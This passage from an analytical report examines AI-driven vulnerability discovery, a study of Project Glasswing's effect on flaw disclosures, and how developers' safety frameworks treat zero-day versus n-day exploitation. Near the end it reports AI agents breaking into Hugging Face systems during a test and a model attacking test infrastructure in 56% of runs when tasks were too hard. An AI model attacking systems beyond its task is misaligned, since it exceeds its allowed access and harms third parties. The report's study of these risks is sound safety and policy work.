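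A mean time to exploit that includes zero-days can rise even when attackers are building exploits faster, if they also exploit many more n-days, each of which adds a positive number to the average. By Google's counts, the share of zero-days among exploited flaws has already fallen to about 62% in 2026. A less negative average for 2026 would therefore not mean that attackers had slowed down.

### Attacks that nobody counts

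For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 239 exploited flaws, VulnCheck counted 495, and CISA listed 82. All three can include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. VulnCheck saw attacks on 61 of its 495 flaws by leaving real vulnerable machines on the internet to attract attackers. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

More observers therefore produce higher counts. A third of the flaws VulnCheck counted were in website content management systems, many of them in WordPress plugins. Patchstack, a WordPress security company, was the first to report attacks on 70 flaws. VulnCheck says the large increase in exploited flaws since 2024 coincides with Patchstack and two similar firms assigning many more CVEs to plugins. Some of that increase must come from old kinds of attack that previously had no CVEs.

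The counts are most likely to miss careful attackers. Charrier and colleagues think they undercount attacks on firewalls and similar devices, because most of these can't run the software that detects intruders. They also suspect that part of the fall in browser attacks is due to attackers hiding them better. AI tools currently make attackers easier to detect. Google says that attackers who use them "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traffic and code behind. So the counts may overstate the share of attacks that use these tools, while missing attackers who use AI only to write an exploit and then remove the traces.

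AI use by defenders is just as hard to count. CVE records have no standard field for it, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without publishing a CVE. Chrome's disclosures rose by 563%, and VulnCheck suspects AI tools are the reason but cannot confirm it. If so, the group that VulnCheck compares with the 1,061 includes many AI-found flaws, which would hide some of any difference between the two groups.

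Published exploit code is poor evidence of attacks. After PHP, a language used to build websites, received two fixes in October, hundreds of proofs of concept that didn't work appeared online. Flashpoint says 19% of the flaws it collected have public or functional exploit code, and calls these flaws immediately weaponisable. That share will grow as models write more exploit code, whether or not the code works.

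The companies that publish these numbers also sell products that the numbers can help promote. VulnCheck sells information about which few flaws are under attack, and concludes that AI's effect has been overhyped. Google sells threat intelligence, and recommends that organisations use it to decide what to patch. Hacktron sells the kind of AI scan that found the BeyondTrust flaw. These interests don't all favour the same conclusion, and VulnCheck published its falling median together with figures that don't support the idea of faster attacks.

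The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is a government body, so it has less commercial interest in the matter. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes its November description of recent attacks by AI agents. The agents exploited no new weaknesses and used tools that ordinary attackers already had. But attackers could now work faster and more persistently at low cost, using open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This supports the view that AI currently helps attackers most with known flaws, but a description of particular incidents can't show how common they are.

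## Did early access to a strong model make firms safer?

Industry-wide counts of attacks can't show what would have happened without AI. Project Glasswing allows a better test, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some firms and withheld it from others. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, compared the two groups to see whether firms with access found more flaws, and whether attackers then exploited more or fewer of them. Firms with access clearly disclosed many more flaws, but whether they became safer is much less certain than the abstract of Mosk's paper suggests.

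### Comparing firms with and without the model

Comparing disclosures before and after April 2026 would mix the effect of Mythos Preview with the effects of everything else that changed that spring. Mosk therefore used difference-in-differences, which also measures the change in a comparison group. For example, if firms with access went from 100 to 300 disclosures a month while firms without it went from 100 to 150, the first group would probably have reached 150 anyway, so access doubled its disclosures. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have grown at the same rate without access, which nobody can observe directly.

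The group with access has 13 members: Glasswing's eleven launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could join later. Mosk used a second comparison group of 26 large firms from other countries, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. They resemble the Glasswing firms more closely, but some may have received Mythos Preview when Anthropic expanded the programme on 2 June, so Mosk's comparisons with them end in May.

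The data cover all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. About 12% of these 177,104 flaws affect a Glasswing firm. Mosk searched vendors' advisories, bug bounty records and code changes for the people who found each flaw, and identified at least one finder for 73% of the CVEs. The dates of the first known attacks come from CISA's and VulnCheck's catalogues.

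### More flaws, and more people finding them

The average Glasswing firm published 29 flaws a month in the six months before the launch and 116 a month in the six months after, about four times as many. The Chinese firms' combined total rose from 157 a month to 193, about 1.2 times as many. The ratio of these increases suggests that access roughly tripled disclosures.

Mosk's main estimate is lower, at about 2.2 times as many disclosures, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month. It averages the proportional change across firms, so Microsoft's growth counts no more than CrowdStrike's. A second estimate, which gives more weight to firms with many flaws, is about three times as many.

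The number of flaws that could do the most damage rose about two and a half times, so the extra flaws were not mostly trivial. Memory errors, which a crash can confirm, roughly doubled, and so did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited longer than three months did not change, so the firms were not simply publishing old reports.

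Firms' own security teams found about 4 flaws a month per firm before they had access to the model and 32 after. Mosk calls this the most direct evidence that the model produced new information inside the firms. But it is only a before-and-after comparison, because the Chinese firms had almost no recorded internal finds to serve as a baseline.

Flaws found by outsiders rose from 18 a month per firm to 54, a larger increase than for flaws found internally. The finders of the remaining flaws are unknown. Some of the outsiders worked for other Glasswing firms, but most had no access to Mythos Preview. Most of the increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024, and publicly available AI probably helped many of them. By March 2026 Chrome's security team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, according to Google (2026), and its *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (2026)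 attributes the growth in security bugs to AI models getting better at finding them. A good part of the rise at Glasswing firms would therefore probably have happened without Glasswing.

### How much of the rise came from Mythos Preview?

Firms with the same access had very different results, and some firms outside the original group also saw large increases.

| Firm | Access to Mythos Preview | Flaws a month, Jan 2024–Mar 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | Jun–Sep 2026 |
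|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From launch | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | From launch | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple | From launch | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | From launch | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | Not at launch | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Adobe | Not at launch | 64 | 53 | 144 |
| Fortinet | Not at launch | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| Tenda | Never | 42 | 49 | 30 |

Oracle's rate grew about 26-fold, more than that of any launch partner. Anthropic has not named the organisations it added in June, so Oracle may have used Mythos Preview, another company's model or both. Fortinet could have bought the same public models as everyone else, yet its disclosures fell. This suggests that results depend heavily on a firm's search effort, as well as on which model it can use.

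Mosk estimates that access raised disclosures by only about 40% relative to the 26 large firms, so the comparison with Chinese firms could exaggerate the effect. But the comparison with large firms covers only April and May, when the gap between Glasswing and Chinese firms was also fairly small. Microsoft said that its April release did not reflect a significant increase in AI-driven discoveries, according to CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*. Chrome's advisories in early April listed only a handful of flaws that Google had found itself, but the one on 5 May listed 100, according to SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI*.

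Google and Microsoft were also using other AI tools. Google built a system based on its own Gemini model to search Chrome, and later added open-weight and proprietary models from other sources, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). It found a flaw more than 13 years old. Microsoft ran a scanning system that combines several models, CyberScoop reports. Mosk's method can't separate the effects of these tools from those of Mythos Preview if the firms began using them more heavily at about the same time.

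Mosk tested whether part of the rise could instead be linked to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and which Chinese firms also couldn't use. When Mosk allows for a separate change from February, the estimates imply a rise of roughly 57% starting that month and a further 63% from access to Mythos Preview. The combined rise is about the same size as in the estimate without the February change, but only around half of it is attributable to Mythos Preview.

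Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) describes the same surge without a comparison group. It counts flaws of high or critical severity at 21 large software producers and projects, including Oracle, Adobe, Mozilla and most of the big Glasswing firms. They published about 1,500 in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. In a follow-up, Epoch AI (2026) put July's total at around 2,500, about five times the old record. Later changes to the CVE records had raised that record from roughly 440 to 490.

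Epoch's count confirms that disclosures rose sharply at important organisations, but it can't show why. Epoch says easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase, and more interest in looking for bugs may explain some too. An earlier Epoch article made the stronger objection that older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching as Glasswing's credits did. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery may lie mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saves a lot of time for the people who check its reports.

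Whether the rise came mainly from the credits or the model may not matter much to a government deciding whether to fund access for defenders. It matters more for deciding whether to keep a model away from attackers, because if money and effort explain most of the rise, attackers with public models could get similar results.

### Thirteen firms and a Chinese comparison group

With only 13 treated firms, one unusual firm could produce a large average effect. Mosk estimated the effect separately for each firm. If access did nothing, an average this strong would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries. Leaving out any one firm gives an estimate of 2.0 to 2.4 times as many disclosures. When Mosk pretended the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared.

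These tests account for chance but not for how Anthropic picked the firms. It chose large US companies whose software matters most, and such companies also had the staff, money and motive to start using AI searches in 2026. The Chinese firms also differ from them in size. Two makers of home and office networking equipment, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for almost half of the Chinese flaws in the twelve months that Mosk compares, and most of the 267 firms publish flaws only occasionally.

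China also has stricter disclosure rules. Since September 2021, vendors have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. Constant rules don't bias the comparison, because the method measures changes, but a crackdown after April 2026 would reduce Chinese disclosures for political reasons and make Glasswing look more effective. Mosk found no sign of a crackdown. After the launch, Chinese vendors published 62 of their own flaws per month, up from 46, and the share published by independent bodies barely changed. Mosk accepts that the authorities could have withheld flaws that never reached a public database.

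The rise in disclosures at firms with access is therefore well established, but its exact size and the share due to Mythos Preview alone are uncertain.

### Fixing kept up with the flaws that firms disclosed

Finding more flaws would help less if vendors then took longer to fix each one. The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, passes flaws found by outsiders to vendors and publishes each one after the vendor ships a fix. Mosk used its records of 658 flaws to measure how long vendors took. If anything, Glasswing vendors seem to have become faster relative to others, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which repackage other people's software and had no access to the model, still took a median of one day to ship fixes for Glasswing firms' flaws.

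Both measures leave out flaws that are still waiting for a fix, and that backlog could be growing. On Mosk's main estimate, the 13 firms together disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, while Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones in the first weeks. The firms also employ large security teams, so we can learn little from their speed about volunteer maintainers.

### Where outside researchers went

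Large vendors pay outside researchers for reports of flaws, and these researchers now had to compete with vendors searching their own code with a strong model. Mosk followed 7,237 outside people and teams who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers who had not worked on it, relative to what each group had reported before. The same specialists reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese firms' code, and were as likely as before to report something in a given month.

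Mosk concludes that AI moved these researchers to code the model had not reached, rather than putting them out of work. If so, firms outside Glasswing also benefited somewhat, because experienced people started searching their products for flaws. That would partly ease the worry that thorough searches of famous software push attackers towards products nobody has checked.

The change is small, however. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on Glasswing code, it comes to about one fewer flaw there every two years. Some of the decline may also have started before anybody had Mythos Preview, since the monthly figures show these researchers' reports on Glasswing code already drifting down during 2025. Mosk chose them because of what they found in 2024, and people tend to find less after a productive year.

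The 57% is also a relative figure. The total number of flaws that outside finders from the 2024 group found in Glasswing firms' code roughly doubled, even though the specialists fell behind, so part of the gap may come from other researchers moving into that code. Google also responded to the flood of reports by limiting Chrome's bounties to submissions that add to what its own teams find, which would discourage specialists whether or not Google had Mythos Preview. Mosk has no data on payments and can't separate these explanations.

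### A smaller share of flaws, but the same number of attacks

Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication, including flaws they were already using before then. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not measurably change, however, so the lower share does not show that the firms' customers suffered fewer attacks. Of the Glasswing firms' flaws published each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months of publication, both before and after the launch.

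A share can fall because its numerator shrinks or its denominator grows. Mosk calls the second case dilution. The alternative is pre-emption, in which defenders fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. The numbers in the table are made up but close to the real ones for a single month.

| What happens | Flaws disclosed | Attacked before disclosure | Attacked in the next three months | Share attacked |
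|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 400 | 4 | 2 | 1.5% |
| Dilution only | 1,000 | 4 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Pre-emption | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Pre-emption, but more n-day attacks | 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 0.6% |
| No pre-emption and many more n-day attacks | 1,000 | 4 | 8 | 1.2% |

The share falls in every row after the first, even the last, where attackers use twice as many flaws as before. The share alone therefore gives almost no information about whether users are safer.

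The rise in disclosures is enough to explain the fall Mosk observed in the share of disclosed flaws that are attacked. If disclosures rise to between 2.2 and 3.1 times their old level and the number of attacked flaws stays the same, that share falls from 1.4% to between about 0.5% and 0.6%. The measured share fell to about 0.5%.

Most of the fall was in the share of flaws that were zero-days. The number of zero-days did not fall, so the change does not fit pre-emption. Mosk explains why the share drops almost automatically. Many zero-days become public because somebody notices an attack, but flaws that a firm finds by scanning its own code do not. Adding hundreds of scanned flaws lowers the zero-day share even if attackers behave exactly as before.

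The paper's body therefore says that the evidence shows the premise of pre-emption (defenders found flaws attackers weren't using) but "not pre-emption itself". The abstract says that AI helped defenders "find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them". This is literally true even if attackers would never have used those flaws, but many readers will take it to mean that the programme prevented attacks.

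Early fixes might still be preventing attacks, but too slowly to see. Attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch. If attackers would otherwise have used 1% of the roughly 2,800 extra flaws that the firms disclosed in six months, spread over the next five years, fixing those flaws would prevent about 28 attacks, or one every two months. Glasswing firms have about four zero-days a month, so nobody could detect a change that small in half a year of data. Preventing 28 zero-day attacks on Windows, Chrome or iPhones would still be a considerable benefit.

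### How little the attack data can rule out

Exploited flaws are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Compared with Chinese firms, the fall in the share is statistically significant within one month but not within three. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, it is significant within three months but not within one. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

The comparison with Chinese firms is especially weak here. Attackers exploited eight flaws in Chinese products within three months of publication, compared with 59 in Glasswing firms' products. Observers also notice attacks on Chinese products much later, at a median of 175 days after publication versus the day of publication for Glasswing firms. Mosk therefore relied on the large non-Chinese firms to test whether the number of attacked flaws had changed.

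That test covers flaws published up to May, before most of the extra disclosures and before Google's industry-wide count of zero-days jumped in August. Mosk says the counts rule out a doubling of attacks on Glasswing firms, though not a moderate change in either direction. This holds for all flaws exploited within three months, where the 95% range runs from a fall of about two-thirds to a rise of almost 40%. But for n-days alone, Mosk's figures imply a range from a fall of about four-fifths to almost a tripling. The data would therefore be compatible with a large increase in attacks that followed disclosure, which is the harm the asymmetry argument predicts.

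Only five Glasswing flaws from the launch period had their first known attack within 90 days after disclosure, too few for Mosk to estimate whether attackers were getting faster.

Some evidence suggests that the extra flaws were useful to attackers. Their scores on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public forecast of whether attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, were about as high as those of earlier flaws. Published exploit code for Glasswing firms' flaws increased by about two-thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, roughly matching the increase in disclosures. Attackers apparently had more flaws to choose from but did not exploit more of them. We would expect this if a shortage of skilled people limits attacks, and it could change if AI takes over more of the work.

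### Attackers who did not have the model

The evidence mainly concerns the discovery of unknown flaws rather than the exploitation of known ones. It supports the claim that developers with a strong model and enough money can find many more flaws in their own products and fix the ones they disclose as quickly as before. It doesn't yet show that this prevented attacks.

Mosk provides much less evidence about the claim that AI makes n-days more dangerous. Attackers had no access to Mythos Preview, so Mosk measured what happens when only defenders have the strongest tool. In the earlier race model, this situation favours defenders most.

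Mosk also had no data on when users installed the fixes, so a flaw counts as fixed once the vendor ships a patch, even if many machines still lack it. However, some disclosures expose nobody because users have nothing to install. This was true of some of the flaws in Microsoft's record July release, which were in online services, according to the Zero Day Initiative (2026). Mosk expects that once attackers have comparable models, the relative abilities of attackers and defenders will decide the race.

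## How do AI developers' safety thresholds treat the two capabilities?

Whether attackers get models as capable as Mythos Preview depends partly on rules that AI developers set for themselves. Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy for dealing with the worst harms their models could cause. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, ability levels at which the company promises stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of this industry association has a framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk, though cyber thresholds can be hard to set and evaluate.

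Where the safety thresholds of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic specify a kind of flaw, they specify zero-days, and none mentions n-days. Developers who applied the asymmetry argument directly would instead restrict n-day exploitation first and leave the discovery of new flaws as open as possible.

### What each threshold covers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber levels. A model that reaches High needs safeguards against misuse before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber level. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists three cyber outcomes to prevent, and the third concerns fraud rather than software flaws. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds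 for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyber.

| Threshold | Operative words | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", or automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Flaws of any kind, or whole attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened systems, or new attack strategies carried out from a general goal | Zero-day exploits, or whole attacks |
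| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Makes an attack easier or cheaper, where the attack causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" | Whole attacks and harm |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | "Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-day vulnerabilities", with the same harm | Zero-day exploits and harm |
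| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | Nothing |

The thresholds that mention flaws combine finding them with exploiting them. A model that found thousands of flaws but couldn't exploit any would probably stay below all of these thresholds, so in that respect the frameworks already allow discovery.

OpenAI's definition of its High level could also cover n-days, because it begins with removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" and gives the two conditions in the table only as examples. But in December 2025 OpenAI described High more narrowly, as models that could write working remote zero-day exploits for well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Under that description, a model could turn every Windows update into exploits and still fall short of High, unless it also helped with the rest of an intrusion.

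Google measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, so its level can include any kind of attack. It recommends that developers protect models at this level from theft, but less strongly than at its strictest levels, partly because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a stolen model. This is a version of the argument that defenders benefit from AI too. For some other dangers, Google has added a lower "tracked" level that covers significant but not severe harm. It has no such level for cyber, though n-day attacks on ordinary companies might belong in one.

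### The clause that Meta dropped

Of these companies, only Meta has written a threshold that takes into account whether attackers or defenders act first. Its earlier framework (Meta, 2025) covered automated exploitation of critical zero-days "before defenders can find and patch them". The same model could therefore be more or less dangerous depending on what defenders did. If a browser's developer had used the model to find and fix flaws before anyone else had access, the model might never have met that description.

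Meta's current version keeps the reference to zero-days but replaces this clause with the one about casualties and financial loss. The idea now appears only in a later step, when a model reaches the operational threshold and Meta promises to study its relative effect on attackers and defenders, considering their motivation, funding and skill. Meta does not list patching speed among these factors.

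A second change matters more for n-days. In 2025, the Cyber 1 outcome was a complete, automated break-in at a large organisation with best-practice protection, and Meta gave "fully patched" as an example of such protection. N-day exploits don't work on fully patched systems, so that threshold effectively excluded them. In the current version, the victim needs only the security practices typical of its kind of organisation. The typical organisation in Verizon's data is far from fully patched, so n-days now count, although Meta doesn't name them.

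Meta also lowered its threshold from a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack to one that could "substantially contribute" to it. Meta says its standards apply to open, restricted and closed releases, but it changed the label on its High level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

### What Mythos Preview's results would trigger

The table applies each threshold to Mythos Preview's published results. The n-day results are the eight Firefox exploits and eight Windows takeovers that Xiao and colleagues reported. The zero-day results are the thousands of flaws in major operating systems, browsers and other software that Anthropic announced in April 2026, along with the exploits the model built for some of them. The verdicts are interpretations, since no company has published a ruling on another company's model.

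| Threshold | N-day results alone | Zero-day results alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Arguably reached | Reached |
| High, as OpenAI explained it in December 2025 | Not reached | Probably reached |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not reached | Arguably reached |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Depends on expected harm | Depends on expected harm |
| Meta, 2025 text, Cyber 2 | Not reached | Depends on how fast defenders find and patch |
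| Meta, current text, Cyber 1 | Arguably reached | Arguably reached |
| Meta, current text, Cyber 2 | Not reached on the wording, perhaps on the test | Probably reached |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold |

One could argue that n-day exploitation reaches OpenAI's High level, because Xiao and colleagues think writing the exploit was the step most limited by scarce expertise. If they are right, a model that writes one for about $2,000 has removed a bottleneck. A counterargument is that the patch had already revealed the flaw, and that the model still can't find victims or avoid detection.

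It is harder to judge whether Mythos Preview meets the Critical threshold. The model found flaws in every major operating system and browser, and Anthropic says it did nearly all of this without human steering. But the threshold requires working exploits in "many" hardened systems, and Anthropic didn't report in its announcement how many systems the model could fully exploit. OpenAI seems to have read "many" fairly generously when it later declared its own model Critical, since the expert assessments it described covered one hardened browser and one hardened operating system.

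Under Meta's current text, the wording and the test can lead to different conclusions. Meta first tests a model on simple hacking puzzles. If the model has at least a 75% chance of solving the puzzles in some category within ten attempts, it moves on to more realistic tests. For example, a model would be High for Cyber 2 if it produced a working demonstration that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. The example does not require the flaw to be new, so an n-day exploit might qualify. For Cyber 1, one realistic challenge is to automate any step of an attack that currently holds attackers back, and exploit writing could easily be such a step.

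Applying Google's level requires an estimate of how much harm would follow. The result may also change while the model stays the same, because Google can consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards when deciding whether a release is acceptable. In April 2026, few outsiders had anything comparable to Mythos Preview. If a rival released an equivalent without safeguards, Google could reasonably conclude that releasing its own version would add little risk.

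### Should zero-days be the trigger?

One argument for tying thresholds to zero-days is that an attacker with a supply of working zero-day exploits can reach even the best-defended targets, including military and industrial systems. A power company that installs every fix is protected against n-days, but it has no fix to install against a zero-day. OpenAI considers new zero-days and other novel methods generally the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce.

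OpenAI and Meta also limit their frameworks to harms that are immediate or that nobody can feasibly remedy. An n-day has a remedy, although a hospital scanner may never receive it and a fast worm may reach systems before the remedy does. Harm from zero-days therefore fits the criterion more easily.

The main objection is that this trigger comes late. A zero-day exploit requires everything that an n-day exploit does, plus finding the flaw. A developer who waits until a model can do both will already have sold models that can attack anyone who patches slowly. Zero-days also may not stay scarce, since AI searches such as Unit 42's now find thousands of them, although mostly in small packages rather than hardened systems.

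The threshold also covers discovery, the ability that helps defenders most under the asymmetry argument. A zero-day threshold avoids this problem only if its safeguards restrict exploits but not the search for flaws.

### Should n-days be the trigger?

N-days do a large share of the damage in practice, as Xiao and colleagues point out, so a threshold that ignores them may miss the most likely harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A single n-day attack will rarely do that much, but many small attacks could if they are counted together. Anthropic puts the global cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, so a 40% rise would add $200 billion a year.

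N-days are also much easier to test. The researcher already knows where the flaw is and has a fixed version to compare, so a script can check whether an exploit works, as in the Firefox test. For zero-days, experts have to confirm that the flaw is real and new, and the developer has to report it and wait for a fix before publishing details.

An n-day threshold would trigger earlier than one for discovering unknown flaws, but perhaps not by much. Newer models seem to need less help from published information than GPT-4 did, so n-day tests may give less warning than they would have two years ago.

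One objection to an n-day threshold is that it could trigger too early to be useful. Even GPT-4o-mini could write proof-of-concept exploits for many flaws in JavaScript packages. A developer that had to withhold every model with this ability would withhold almost everything it sells, and attackers would lose little because they could use other models. To be useful, the threshold would have to specify hard targets and a level of success.

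That level affects which models trigger safeguards. In the results from Xiao and colleagues, four of the six models would have triggered them if any working Firefox exploit were enough, but only Mythos Preview would have if the rule required a Windows takeover. No model would have met a threshold of exploits for half of either set, since Mythos Preview managed 8 of 18 and 8 of 21.

Attackers also have more known flaws than they use, so a model that makes more known flaws exploitable may not increase attacks in proportion. This objection is weaker if AI also takes over the other steps of an attack.

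### Should patching speed be the trigger?

The third option is to ask whether defenders can keep up, as Meta did in 2025. The break-even condition for disclosure supports this approach, because the harm from a fast exploit depends on how long users stay unpatched. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly recommends that the United States shift towards constant monitoring and quick repair, with AI models finding flaws and helping experts develop and deploy patches.

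A simple version of the rule would require safeguards when a model can turn a fix into an exploit faster than users install the fix. People could already do this before AI, since RAND's exploit developers typically needed less time than the organisations in Verizon's data took to patch. AI may let many more people do it, for many more flaws, and a rule based only on speed would measure neither change.

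The rule would also be hard to apply. Patching times range from hours to never, and a developer can't control or easily measure them. The developer would choose the estimate that decides whether it may release its own product, which gives it a reason to be optimistic about defenders. A model could also become dangerous overnight because someone found a flaw in equipment that nobody can update.

Patching speed is therefore more useful for setting the terms of a model's release than for deciding whether the model needs safeguards. A developer could decide in advance what triggers safeguards, then use patching data to decide how long defenders should have exclusive access to the model. Meta's promised study of attackers and defenders could provide some of that data if it covered patching.

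### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

In December 2025, before any of its models had reached its High level, OpenAI said it would plan and evaluate as if each new model might be High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports the evidence, which came from capture-the-flag exercises, where the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. These exercises measure general hacking skill, and a good score does not show that a model can exploit a real n-day or find a real zero-day.

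In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, published with the model, describes this classification as a precaution. OpenAI says it later assessed other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High but not Critical.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a new model, Astra, had met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both n-day and zero-day tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of known V8 flaws. Mythos Preview had run its own code through 18 of 41 flaws in that set. OpenAI was worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on these flaws and used far fewer tokens.

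While working on these known flaws, Astra found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain, which combines several flaws. Models in ExploitGym also often abandoned the flaw they started with and used another. A strong model's n-day score may therefore partly reflect zero-day ability, and a developer who wants to test the two separately has to check which flaw each exploit used.

The expert-led tests matched the wording of the threshold more closely. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. These attacks got through the sandbox that the Firefox and V8 tests of known flaws had left out. But OpenAI ran the tests on its own model and has published only a summary, not the exploits,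 so outsiders have to trust its judgement that the systems were "many" and "critical". It had little commercial reason to exaggerate, because the designation delayed its product.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It then concluded that the strengthened safeguards were sufficient for release. Following the threshold's wording, two of the safeguards' aims are to stop malicious users from developing exploits for previously unknown flaws in hardened critical systems and from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. These two aims don't include blocking exploits for known flaws, although OpenAI also trains Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests in general. In the ExploitGym tests, the filters on GPT-5.5 had also blocked work on n-days. OpenAI's filters therefore cover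 more in practice than its Critical threshold does.

The safeguards also address the danger of a model attacking without being asked, which the asymmetry argument doesn't cover because it concerns which humans benefit from a capability. While running ExploitGym, a test of n-day skill, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tested whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure when the assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of simulated runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

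Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, although no cyber threshold required it to. A policy update that took effect five days before the Glasswing announcement had clarified that the company may pause development or take other measures even when the policy doesn't require them (Anthropic, 2026, version history). Anthropic too relied on both kinds of evidence, supporting its account of the model with zero-days the model had found and with CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws.

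Anthropic acted quickly at its own discretion here, but outsiders can't hold a company to a decision that no rule required. Anthropic could release a similar model next time without breaking a published cyber commitment. A threshold doesn't guarantee a limited release either. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale with filters, although it was not far behind Mythos Preview in the ExploitGym tests. The two companies seem to have differed mainly in how much they trusted their filters. Anthropic said it wanted to improve its filters on a less dangerous Opus model before releasing models like Mythos Preview widely.

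Competition affects both approaches. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The same problem applies to n-day exploits, because an attacker needs only one capable model without working filters.

### Giving defenders access first

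Companies usually justify restricting a model with the discovery half of the asymmetry argument. The *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing launch partner, describes the limits on new models as an attempt to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The Frontier Model Forum also treats the ability to find zero-days as useful or dangerous depending on who controls it. If a fix protects everybody, a few well-placed developers with early access can protect millions of people.

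Vetted access helps with n-days only by keeping a model that writes strong exploits away from attackers while, for example, a hospital catches up on updates. It does not make the hospital install them sooner. Meanwhile, each fix that the vetted developers publish gives attackers with other models a new flaw to study. So early access helps most when developers use the period to shorten the patch gap as well as to search their code.

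Developers vet users and give them different levels of access. Glasswing's members now belong to the Specialized Access tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Meta says it will consider giving major software companies, widely used open-source projects and security services access that others don't get. Meta would also re-test a model with protections such as rate limits, identity checks and logging in place.

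Vetting concentrates power over who gets to defend themselves. Large companies can prove who they are and what they protect, but a volunteer who maintains a small package may have only a history of code contributions to show. Mosk found that most of the rise in flaws reported by outsiders came from people with no credited finds in 2024. A programme that required a track record would have excluded many of them.

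Verified accounts are also worth stealing because they give access to a model with fewer filters. This risk grows with the number of members, so a developer can't remove the unfairness by admitting everyone who asks.

### Defenders who need an exploit

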